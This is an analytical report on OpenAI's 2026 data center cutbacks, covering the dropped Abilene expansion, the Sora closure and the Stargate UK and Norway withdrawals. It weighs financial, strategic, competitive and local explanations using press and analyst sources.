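# OpenAI's 2026 data center cutbacks and turn to coding, and where the Stargate UK pause fits

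## OpenAI's data center plans and what it cut in early 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, needs compute, the processing power used to train AI models and run them for users. Compute comes from GPUs, chips supplied mostly by Nvidia and housed by the tens of thousands in data centers. During 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of new data centers, most of them under the name Stargate.

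In the spring of 2026 OpenAI made four decisions that seemed at odds with its data center plans. It dropped an expansion of the main Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas. It closed the app for Sora, its video generator. It concentrated on business customers and on coding, where its product Codex competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. And it paused Stargate UK, a plan to run its models on chips in Britain. The UK pause came only 34 days after the first report of the Texas decision.

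The four decisions may or may not have formed a single retreat. If they did, OpenAI could have been retreating from spending, from building, from side products, or just from a couple of sites. The answer depends largely on what OpenAI had originally promised, and to whom.

### How OpenAI gets its compute

OpenAI mostly rents data centers that a developer builds and an operator runs. In practice, more companies are involved. In *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Siegler pieced together the arrangement at Abilene from reports in the Financial Times and The Information. The developer, Crusoe, builds the campus and owns it jointly with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and a fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Oracle, the software and cloud company, leases the whole site for 15 years, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI.

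The owners raised $15 billion for the site. About $5 billion of that was cash from Crusoe and Blue Owl, and JPMorgan provided most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion more on 400,000 chips. The Stargate company had not contributed any money to the site.

(Most accounts treat Oracle as the operator, because it runs the computers. Crusoe runs the building, according to The Decoder, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a research group's database of data centers, likewise lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and not as operator of the facility.)

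A bank will lend against a half-built data center if a tenant has already signed a lease, because the rent will repay the loan. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) describes the first Abilene loan, for $2.3 billion, as backed by a large corporate tenant's long-term lease of the entire project. That tenant, Oracle, owes the rent whatever happens to OpenAI, so a default by OpenAI would hit Oracle first. But Oracle took on the lease and the chips to rent them to OpenAI, a young company whose revenue in year ten of a 15-year lease is very hard to predict.

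OpenAI's current revenue is far too small to cover its data center plans. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Its agreement with Oracle alone exceeds $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. The payments presumably start low and rise as buildings open, but OpenAI can meet them only if its sales multiply or investors keep funding its cash burn (the cash it spends beyond what it takes in). OpenAI forecasts revenue above $280 billion in 2030, and lenders to the data center builders are indirectly relying on that forecast.

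By late 2025, SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or build for it, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025), a Financial Times analysis. Blue Owl, Crusoe and similar firms were relying on OpenAI deals to service another $28 billion in debt, and banks were discussing a further $38 billion in loans for Oracle and the developer Vantage. OpenAI had so far deliberately left the borrowing to its partners. A senior executive described the strategy as working out how to "leverage other people's balance sheets".

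That strategy is limited by how much lenders are willing to lend. Banks usually sell pieces of a very large loan to other investors. But many potential buyers of the loans for the Oracle and OpenAI projects already held as much Oracle debt as they could take, so the banks had to keep more than they had expected and ran up against their own caps on lending to one company, according to eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting.

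One way around the problem is a financing guarantee, in which a stronger company promises to pay the lender or landlord if the tenant can't. OpenAI's largest lease came with one. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had taken a 10-year lease on a site that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own, and that Nvidia had agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "OpenAI will pay the lease".

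### Stargate and the price of a gigawatt

OpenAI introduced Stargate on January 21, 2025. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. The first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was chairman.

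That text gives no figure for electric power, the usual measure of a large data center's size. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described the January promise as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about as much electricity as a million American homes use. By then OpenAI was also calling Stargate an "overarching AI infrastructure platform," a looser arrangement than a company, which included its deals with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave. OpenAI has also used the name for projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain. So there is no single Stargate budget from which to subtract a canceled site.

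Dividing $500 billion by 10 GW gives a rough price of $50 billion per gigawatt, and the other announcements give similar figures. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) put its planned capacity at nearly 7 GW and the investment at over $400 billion, or a little under $60 billion per gigawatt. At Abilene, $15 billion for the site and $40 billion for chips, spread over 1.2 GW, comes to about $46 billion per gigawatt.

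Outside estimates vary more widely. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia estimated $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn put the cost at up to $47 billion for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

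Estimates of cost per gigawatt vary partly because some count only the power used by the computers, while others count the whole site's power. A data center also needs power for cooling and lighting, so its total power is typically about 1.3 times its server power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and companies do not always specify which they mean. The Abilene campus has 1.2 GW of total power and 824 MW of server power. Estimates of its total cost also differ. Epoch AI estimates $31.2 billion for the finished campus, while the figures in the press reports add up to $55 billion.

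The average also combines the costs of things that wear out at very different rates. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of Epoch AI's $44 billion, and a tenant at the frontier of AI will want to replace it within a few years, while the building lasts much longer. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of server capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year. That figure rises to $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

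OpenAI does not pay the $50 billion itself. At the average price, a 600 MW expansion of Abilene would have cost $30 billion, but the developer and its lenders would have paid for construction, and Oracle would probably have paid for the chips. By dropping the expansion, OpenAI avoided years of rent, most of it due after 2026. That complicates the explanation that the company cut data centers because it was short of cash that spring.

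### February to April 2026

The events that commentators later strung together ran as follows.

- February 20: OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, Ghaffary reported. It had earlier spoken of more than $1.4 trillion "in the coming years".
- March 6: Oracle and OpenAI had given up expanding the Abilene campus after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). The eight buildings already under way there were not part of the decision.
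- March 24: OpenAI announced the end of Sora, six months after launching the standalone app. Disney, which had agreed to license characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, wound down the partnership too, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported.
- March 27: Crusoe said it would put up two more buildings and a 900 MW power plant at Abilene for Microsoft, right beside OpenAI's campus. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, noted that Microsoft still owned roughly 27% of OpenAI.
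- March 31: OpenAI (2026) closed a funding round with $122 billion in "committed capital", at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money.
- April 9: OpenAI paused Stargate UK and gave regulation and the cost of energy as its reasons.

OpenAI's turn to coding and business customers continued throughout this period, so it has no single date. March 6 is the date of a news report about Abilene. Nobody has published the date of OpenAI's decision, so the events appear close together partly because of when reporters learned of them.

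Abilene had lost would-be tenants before, so another company passing on space there was fairly ordinary. Elon Musk's xAI walked away from a deal with Oracle for the site because construction was too slow for Musk, and Microsoft then declined to take on the lease, by Siegler's account. That is how OpenAI came to be there.

On April 9, news reports began linking the separate items. In *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data centre citing energy costs*, Bergen wrote for Bloomberg that the pause came as OpenAI "reins in ambitious spending plans" before an expected stock market listing. Bergen added that the company had been closing side projects under growing competition from Anthropic and Google, and cited Sora and the Texas expansion. Semafor made the link more directly the same day, writing that the pause reflected "a shift in OpenAI's investment strategy", as did the cuts to the Texas expansion and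 the video app and the refocusing on coding and business users.

Bloomberg and Semafor list the same events but explain them differently. Bloomberg's opening line describes OpenAI as spending less with future shareholders in mind, while Semafor describes it as moving its money and attention to where the competition is. A company could do either without the other. OpenAI's own statement supports neither explanation, since it mentions only British conditions and ends with a promise to go ahead when they improve. Neither outlet quoted anyone at OpenAI who connected the UK pause with Texas or Sora. The reporters inferred that connection, which was reasonable on the day, but their evidence was mostly the timing.

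The events also differ in size. In Texas, OpenAI gave up 600 MW. In Britain, it had talked of up to 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 over time. An Abilene building holds about 50,000 GPUs on 103 MW of server power, and at that ratio the full British plan would need about 64 MW. The Texas expansion was therefore about 6% of a 10 GW program, and Stargate UK was well under 1%. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published eight days after the UK pause, still found active development at all seven US sites, with over 9 GW planned between them but only 0.6 GW running.

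If OpenAI made a large cut, it must be in the February figures, where $600 billion replaced $1.4 trillion. Those figures are also the least backed by actual construction.

### Plans, targets and contracts

In news reports and company announcements, a compute "commitment" can be a signed contract to buy capacity for years or only an executive's statement of what the company intends to do. Many of the arguments over whether OpenAI "canceled" or "broke" anything in 2026 are about which kind of commitment it had made.

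The Abilene expansion was a non-binding plan. OpenAI's September 2025 announcement called it an "additional potential expansion of 600 megawatts", and Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes what fell through in March as a "never-finalized expansion lease". Targets such as 10 GW of Stargate sites or $600 billion by 2030 are also non-binding, so a company can revise them quickly without owing anyone money.

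Non-binding agreements are harder to interpret, because both parties have signed a document. OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Stargate UK grew out of a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI and the British government signed in July 2025. The project had a developer, Nscale, and a location in one of the government's AI Growth Zones, areas that get help with planning and power for data centers. But OpenAI had not committed to buying any of its capacity. It promised only to "explore offtake" (an agreement to buy a data center's capacity) of the first 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and Nscale's announcement used the same phrase. The pause came on April 9, nine days after that quarter ended.

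Walking away from a binding contract, by contrast, costs money. Oracle's 15-year lease at Abilene and OpenAI's 10-year lease in Ohio are both binding. But binding commitments can still have conditions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon put into OpenAI's March funding round depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The $122 billion of "committed capital" includes that $35 billion.

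OpenAI broke no known data center contract that spring. It let one unsigned lease go and stopped exploring one purchase. Sora was the exception among the cuts, because it was a working product with users and Disney as a partner. Dropping the unsigned data center deals cost OpenAI little, but that doesn't show why it dropped them. The cuts may have been minor, or the company may have been running short of money, since a company in that position would also start with deals it had not signed.

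On March 9, Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" and said it had completed the leasing for its whole 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow replied that the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track, but that the companies were not going ahead with the expansion lease. Oracle did not deny that the expansion had been dropped, which was the subject of Bloomberg's report.

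## Four explanations for the cuts

In the spring of 2026, commentators gave four main explanations for OpenAI's cuts: it wanted to use its compute better, it was short of money, it was responding to Anthropic and Google, or it had made several unrelated decisions at about the same time. Many commentators combined two of these explanations, and few said how they would distinguish between them.

By mid-April there was another cut to explain. On April 15, six days after the UK pause, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips at a campus near Narvik, in the far north of Norway, that had carried the Stargate name. OpenAI had discussed capacity there with Nscale, which was also its developer in Britain, but never concluded a deal, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

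Keegan, in *OpenAI pulls out of Stargate Norway, hands data center off to Microsoft*, counted the Norwegian withdrawal as OpenAI's third retreat from a part of Stargate, after Texas and Britain. That count makes the retreat look larger than it was, because the whole Norwegian site was to draw 230 MW and OpenAI had considered renting at most half of its computing capacity, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI pulls out of Norway deal with Microsoft as substitute*. But three dropped sites in six weeks are harder to attribute to chance than two, and most of the people who saw a single cause behind the cuts were looking at a list like Keegan's.

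### Choice: better uses for scarce compute

According to this explanation, OpenAI would have dropped some sites and products even if it had had plenty of money, because compute is scarce and those were worth much less to it than others. A chip being used to make video clips can't be used to write code at the same time.

Sachin Katti, the executive in charge of expanding OpenAI's compute, said of the Texas site that the company "considered expanding it further" but put the capacity in other locations, Tom's Hardware reported. Anissa Gardizy, a reporter at The Information, found that OpenAI had turned down the expansion several weeks before the news broke, and that Oracle had kept planning it for a different AI customer, so she rejected the idea that demand for AI computing was cooling. Siegler wrote in *Microsoft Steals a Stargate* that OpenAI turned down the expansion because it was meant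 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and OpenAI preferred a site it could equip entirely with the newer Vera Rubin.

Philbert Shih, who follows the data center market for Structure Research, drew a similar conclusion in *Large-scale hyperscale and neocloud deals driving more leasing as global expansion continues* (2026). He noted that OpenAI's exit had set off talk of weak demand or a bubble, and took Microsoft's later arrival as further evidence that demand persisted. That is a good answer to people who thought the AI boom was ending, but it helps much less in deciding whether OpenAI left by choice or for lack of money, because a site can be attractive to Microsoft and still be more than OpenAI can afford.

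For Sora, the argument is about chips OpenAI already had. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app used a lot of compute at a time when every leading AI company was short of it. Sharp and Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, concluded that Altman "would rather have the GPUs" and saw the closure as a sign that OpenAI was serious about business customers. Jan-Erik Asplund, of the research firm Sacra, made the fullest case in *Why Sora failed* (2026). He argued that OpenAI was moving GPUs from video to coding and business products, where they could earn more, and leaving video to Google and ByteDance. Both have profits to spend on video and huge video platforms to supply training data.

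At about the time Sora closed, Altman gave up overseeing safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building data centers at unprecedented scale", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*. A chief executive who had lost interest in data centers would hardly do that. (Raising capital is on the same list, though, so the change also suits people who think the problem was money.)

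This explanation could fit almost any cut, because a company that cuts one project nearly always spends the savings on another and can always call the second a better use. The claim has little content unless the compute appears elsewhere. Katti did not say where the Texas capacity would go, and OpenAI named no alternative site in its statement on Britain.

### Money: more promised than OpenAI could finance

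The money explanation has more steps.

1. OpenAI has agreed to buy far more compute than its revenue can cover.
2. The bills are fixed, while revenue may disappoint.
3. Investors and lenders have to cover the difference, and by early 2026 they were becoming choosier.
4. So OpenAI dropped deals it had not yet signed, along with products that lost money, and tried to look disciplined before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

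In *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, supplied figures for the first two steps. Rolfes counted over $1.15 trillion in infrastructure obligations. In 2027, the Oracle contract alone would cost more than OpenAI's projected net revenue of $53 billion. OpenAI had also missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026.

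Rolfes overstated the case in writing that the obligations "do not flex downward". The total includes $100 billion for Nvidia that was covered only by a letter of intent. By March, Nvidia's chief executive was saying that the accompanying $100 billion investment was probably "not in the cards", CNBC reported. But the point about Oracle doesn't depend on the total, because a company with one contract larger than its expected revenue has a good reason not to sign another lease, even if it has plenty of cash at the time. This also answers the objection that dropping the Texas expansion saved OpenAI little in 2026.

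One explanation is that lenders were reluctant to fund the data centers. CNBC cited earlier reporting that OpenAI had meant to own or directly lease some Stargate campuses, but changed course after it ran into construction problems and struggled to get loans. *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, by Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer long skeptical of OpenAI's finances, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft ended up with the extra capacity at Abilene because lenders were uncomfortable about funding more compute for Oracle. Zitron concluded that OpenAI "does not actually have the money to pay Oracle" over the life of the contract.

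Zitron may be right about that, but the lenders' discomfort is only indirect evidence. They were worried about Oracle, and a richer OpenAI might have run into the same caps on lending to Oracle.

People who favor the money explanation disagree about how serious OpenAI's money problems were. In Network World's *OpenAI pulls out of a second Stargate data center deal* (2026), Yuri Goryunov, chief information officer of the consultancy Acceligence, thought OpenAI was trying to reduce its commitments "before they run out of money". Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech Research Group, quoted in the same article, saw a company "tightening its belt a bit" and put the cuts slightly nearer to a nothingburger than to a business-ending event. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, told CNBC that OpenAI was trying "to show a little bit more fiscal responsibility" because the market disliked its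 reckless spending.

Newman describes a company that wants to look careful, and Goryunov describes one that can't pay. If OpenAI couldn't pay, it would have to cut its largest commitments and keep cutting, whereas if it mainly wanted to impress future shareholders, it could choose things that cost little to drop and were certain to make the news. The cuts of that spring look more like an effort to impress shareholders, because they were unsigned deals and a famous app. Axios made roughly this argument about Sora in *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), writing that flashy, unprofitable products were always going to be the first to go before an IPO.

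Om Malik, a veteran technology writer, went furthest in this direction in *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's leaders told staff to focus, and said it had "reviewed" a transcript of the meeting. Malik took that word to mean that OpenAI had leaked the transcript on purpose, for the bankers and institutions who would price its shares. The word is weak evidence, because newspapers also use it for documents that a company never wanted them to see. Malik's better evidence is a Reuters report from the same week that OpenAI was negotiating a joint venture of about $10 billion with private equity firms to sell its products to the companies they own, which also helped the story it would tell investors. Malik did not think that story was false, and he described the disorganization inside OpenAI as real.

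The most direct evidence about money came from inside the company. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's directors had been examining its data center deals more closely and had questioned Altman's efforts to get more compute while business was slowing. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which sometimes put them at odds with Altman, according to an excerpt of the article in Climateer Investing (2026). Friar also doubted that OpenAI's internal controls would be ready for an IPO by the end of the year, according to a longer extract posted by Low (2026).

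Altman and Friar jointly called the reports of friction "ridiculous", but the Journal's account deserves weight because it rests on several people who knew about the discussions. Rolfes argued that executives who feel compelled to deny something like this are usually denying something close to the truth, which is a poor argument because an admission would have counted against them too. If the Journal's sources were right, Altman wanted more data centers that spring, while Friar and the board worried about the cost. The reason for each cut may therefore depend on who made the decision.

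Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not really short of cash. It had just closed its $122 billion funding round, and Rolfes noted that it planned to nearly double its staff of 4,500 by the end of the year, which a company about to run out of cash would be unlikely to do. The technology analyst Gene Munster accepted that the reports of trouble were true but called the reaction "an example of over-analyzing", according to the headline of *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026).

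### Competition: no room for side quests

OpenAI's managers were the first to blame competition. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff in March that they could not miss their moment "because we are distracted by side quests", and called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call", according to Quartz. The argument is that Anthropic had found business customers would pay most for help with coding, while OpenAI had spread its people and chips over video, a web browser, shopping and hardware. On this view, OpenAI had to drop most of those projects to catch up.

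Anthropic's growth makes the alarm easy to understand. Malik put its annualized revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $19 billion by mid-March, with Claude Code accounting for most of the increase. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that ChatGPT was also losing consumers to Google's Gemini while Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI's sales to companies. The release of Gemini 3 had already led Altman to declare a "code red", according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*.

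Siegler, in *So Long, Sora*, inferred Anthropic's role from a change of plan. Earlier reports had suggested that OpenAI would close the separate app and move video into ChatGPT, but within a few weeks it dropped video altogether. Siegler thought the reason was panic over Anthropic's success, together with the approaching IPO and the high cost of making video. This is a better argument than noting that the two companies compete, because it explains why OpenAI dropped video instead of moving it into ChatGPT. But it doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of money, and Siegler doesn't claim that it does.

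Altman later confirmed part of this account. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, he told Time in August that OpenAI had made "some missteps" over products and had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

Competition explains the product cuts much better than the data center cuts. A company that is losing to a rival would normally want more compute, and OpenAI thought it was ahead on compute. The executive Denise Dresser told employees in a memo that OpenAI had seen the need for compute earlier than Anthropic and now had "a real structural advantage", according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Another OpenAI memo, quoted by Low, described caution about data center spending as "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". This weakens Semafor's idea of a single shift, because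 giving up GPUs in Britain would hardly help Codex.

Competition from Anthropic may have contributed to the data center cuts indirectly, through OpenAI's finances. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic had about one-twelfth of OpenAI's infrastructure obligations while it was taking OpenAI's customers. An investor comparing the two companies before an IPO could reasonably ask why OpenAI needed such larger obligations.

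### Separate causes

The cuts may also have had separate causes. OpenAI had different partners in Texas, in Britain and for Sora. If each project had a problem serious enough to end it, no common cause is needed to explain the cuts, and they look like a retreat only when the headlines are read together.

Nobody seems to have argued this for all the cuts together; the case comes from people who each looked closely at one. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) called the British pause "a geographic exception", citing power prices more than four times those in the United States and unsettled rules on training AI with copyrighted work. Luke James complained in Tom's Hardware that news outlets had reduced the Abilene decision to the word "canceled" when it had several causes: failed financing talks, late power and a coming generation of chips. Justin Patterson, an analyst at KeyBanc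 Capital Markets, thought Sora's problem was its audience, writing that even with all OpenAI's resources it "could not attract and retain an engaged audience", in a note quoted by Grzybowski in *OpenAI: The Side Quest Problem*.

Data centers often run into local trouble. Walid Saad, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, told CNBC that a one-gigawatt site can take three to ten years to build and that permits and processes vary by location. After bad weather knocked out part of the Abilene site, Altman made a similar point at a conference in March, saying "so much stuff goes wrong".

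But if something is always going wrong, local problems can't fully explain why OpenAI walked away in 2026 from places it had welcomed in 2025. British power was already expensive when OpenAI announced Stargate UK. By The Next Web's own figures, the queue for grid connections had tripled to 125 GW by June 2025, three months before the announcement. OpenAI must have either learned something new about Britain or become less willing to put up with problems it already knew about. The Next Web allowed for the second possibility later in the same article, observing that companies preparing an IPO tend to avoid open-ended foreign commitments and that the pause fits this pattern.

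Norway fits this explanation poorly too. The Next Web lists it among the countries with cheap industrial power. Yet six days after OpenAI blamed the cost of energy in Britain, it emerged that the company had not signed a deal in Norway either.

Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, offered a compromise in Network World. Levy thought local opposition and supply problems had made simple projects risky, and that OpenAI was sensibly cutting its losses as each went bad. On this view, OpenAI cut back for a more general reason, such as caution about money, and chose which sites to drop based on their local problems.

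### Which explanations can be true together

Competition and choice are compatible explanations, because OpenAI could choose to move its chips in response to competition. Asplund's account of Sora uses both. Competition and money are also compatible, since losing customers to Anthropic leaves OpenAI with less revenue to pay Oracle. *After the Wave* (2026), from a Fudan University center, uses all three explanations, attributing the end of Sora to a combination of operating costs, competition and changed priorities.

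The explanations based on choice and on money conflict, at least for the data centers. Suppose a bank had offered to finance the Texas expansion on generous terms. OpenAI would still have declined if it really preferred other sites, but would have accepted if money was the obstacle. A company short of money also has to choose, and will naturally give up its worst sites first, but in that case the shortage explains why there were cuts, and the choice explains only which sites were cut.

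Observers could see either one in the same deal. After Microsoft took the Norwegian capacity, a person familiar with the matter told Network World that Microsoft would supply OpenAI with computing power from the site. Alvin Nguyen of the research firm Forrester saw this as a quick way to add capacity without heavy investment, and Goryunov called it "prudent financial engineering". But OpenAI would have rented from Nscale too, so it was never going to pay for the building. It probably avoided a long new commitment, especially if the Norwegian chips count toward the $250 billion it had already promised to spend with Microsoft. The drawback, Levy pointed out, is that OpenAI has less control over compute it gets through a competitor.

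Later events can help separate the explanations. Microsoft's interest in the abandoned sites is the weaker evidence, because Microsoft wants nearly all the capacity it can get. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, calculated that Microsoft can earn as much per megawatt from OpenAI's models as OpenAI does, without paying to train them. The change in OpenAI's total planned compute is a better test, because a company that is only rearranging its compute should end up with about as much as before.

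| If this is the main cause | Total planned compute afterward | Do others want the abandoned sites? | Where do freed chips and staff go? | Do other firms leave the same places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Steady or higher, at other sites | Yes, if their needs differ from OpenAI's | To the products worth most per chip | No |
| Money | Lower, at least until funding improves | Yes, if they can borrow more easily | Partly nowhere: smaller compute bills and slower hiring | Only if they are short of money too |
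| Competition | Steady or higher | Yes | To coding and business products | No |
| Separate causes | About the same | In some places but not others | Sora's go wherever there is a shortage; the unbuilt sites free none | Yes, where the local problem affects everyone, as with British power prices |

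## Why OpenAI dropped the Texas expansion

The Abilene expansion was about three times the size of OpenAI's dropped British and Norwegian capacity combined, so it matters more than any other site in judging whether OpenAI cut back by choice or for lack of money. The evidence mostly favors choice. OpenAI seems to have turned the space down because it would arrive late, with chips that would be a generation old by then. There was also trouble over financing, but much of it was probably Oracle's.

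### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI and Oracle dropped only the expansion and kept the eight-building campus. An internal fact sheet by Oracle (2025) had listed the two separately the previous September.

News reports described the expansion either as 600 MW or as growth from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. These figures don't quite match, since adding 600 MW to 1.2 GW gives 1.8 GW. The difference may be rounding, but more likely the 600 MW counted only the power for the computers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that Oracle had pushed OpenAI to take six more buildings. Each existing building has 103 MW of server power, so six more would have 618 MW. At the existing campus's ratio of total power to server power, they would need about 900 MW including cooling and everything else. That would bring the site to 2.1 GW, the size Epoch AI gives for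 OpenAI's original plan.

(The Financial Times reported at least two buildings, according to Digital Today. That could still be the same amount of power. The two buildings that Microsoft later ordered there will have 336 MW of server power each, as Crusoe (2026) announced, or 672 MW together. This also explains why news reports gave Microsoft's site as 700 MW while Crusoe called it 900 MW.)

If the 600 MW was server power, the expansion would have cost about $45 billion at Stargate's average price, not $30 billion. Even $45 billion is less than a tenth of the whole program's cost.

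### What the companies and the reporters said

Six accounts of the decision came out within five days.

- On March 6, Bloomberg blamed slow talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, adds that OpenAI had changed its demand forecasts and that a winter outage had damaged its relations with Crusoe.
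- The same day, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that another campus already being built would supply the 600 MW, according to The Manila Times' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* (2026).
- OpenAI's Sachin Katti wrote on X that the company had chosen to put the capacity in other locations and had more than half a dozen sites under development, as O'Brien reported.
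- On March 9, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect".
- Also on March 9, Gardizy (2026), in *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion*, blamed the wait for power. The expansion would have no electricity for about a year, and by then Nvidia would be selling better chips.
- On March 10, Oracle issued a second statement, which said that Abilene "remains on schedule" and that any claim of delay there was inaccurate.

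Most of these claims are compatible. Katti said where the capacity would go but not why the talks had failed, and so neither confirmed nor denied Bloomberg's report about financing. The two causes Bloomberg reported could also have reinforced each other, because every month spent arguing about loans brought the expansion closer to the release of the next chips. The change in demand forecasts is harder to interpret because TechRadar does not report whether OpenAI's forecasts had gone up or down. A lower forecast would fit badly with Katti's claim that the capacity had only moved.

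Oracle's denial doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report either, because Oracle didn't mention the expansion lease. Tom's Hardware suggests Oracle used strong language because shareholders were already suing it over what it had disclosed about its data center program.

Part of the denial supports Katti. In the text Capacity quoted, Oracle said it had finished leasing "the additional 4.5GW" for OpenAI. In a September fact sheet, Oracle had put the combined capacity of the Abilene campus, the expansion and three new sites at over 5.5 GW. Subtracting the campus's 1.2 GW leaves a little over 4.3 GW, so Oracle was apparently counting the expansion toward the 4.5 GW. If it had leased the full amount by March without the expansion, it must have leased replacement capacity elsewhere.

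But Oracle may have filled that gap before the talks collapsed. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow mentioned a site near Detroit among the additional projects, and Epoch AI dates the start of construction there to the last quarter of 2025. In that case, Katti's statement could be true even if OpenAI ordered nothing new in March and only decided that the sites it already had were enough. w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?* (2026) noted that nobody had announced which campus would take the 600 MW.

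The reports disagree about who dropped the expansion. Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI scrapped the plan together, and The Decoder wrote that both passed on it because of the power delay. According to Gardizy, OpenAI declined weeks earlier and Oracle kept planning the expansion for a different AI customer. The reports may describe different stages, with OpenAI leaving first and Oracle giving up later. If so, Oracle's reasons may not explain OpenAI's decision.

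### New chips and old sites

Nvidia planned to start shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the second half of 2026. The expansion would get power in spring 2027 at the earliest, so OpenAI would have started a multiyear contract with Blackwell chips that were already out of date. Nvidia also planned an improved Rubin for 2027 and another generation for 2028.

A tenant with a fixed supply of electricity wants as much computing as possible from each megawatt. Tom's Hardware says that Rubin cuts the cost per token (a short piece of text that a language model processes as a unit) to about a tenth of Blackwell's, which is presumably a best case. A comparison of two real sites shows a smaller advantage. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a newer campus that the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI 20 km from the first one.

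| Epoch AI's estimates | Abilene campus | Shackelford campus (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Server power | 824 MW | 1,400 MW |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $53.0 billion |
| Computing power, in units of one Nvidia H100 (an older chip) | 1.0 million | 3.6 million |
| Cost per megawatt | $38 million | $38 million |
| H100 units per megawatt | about 1,240 | about 2,590 |

The Abilene and Shackelford campuses cost the same per megawatt, but Shackelford, the newer one, should provide about twice as much computing for the money. With 600 MW of server power, OpenAI could have the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s using Abilene's chips or about 1.55 million using Shackelford's. The Shackelford figures are projections that assume chips keep improving at roughly the usual rate, but even a much smaller gain would be a good reason to prefer newer chips.

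The chip argument explains why OpenAI would refuse the deal Oracle was offering, but OpenAI could have asked for Rubin chips instead, since nobody had built the expansion yet. The land was suitable, since Crusoe says it designed Microsoft's buildings on the neighboring land for the next generation of chips. Perhaps OpenAI did ask, and that was part of the "changing needs" that held up the talks.

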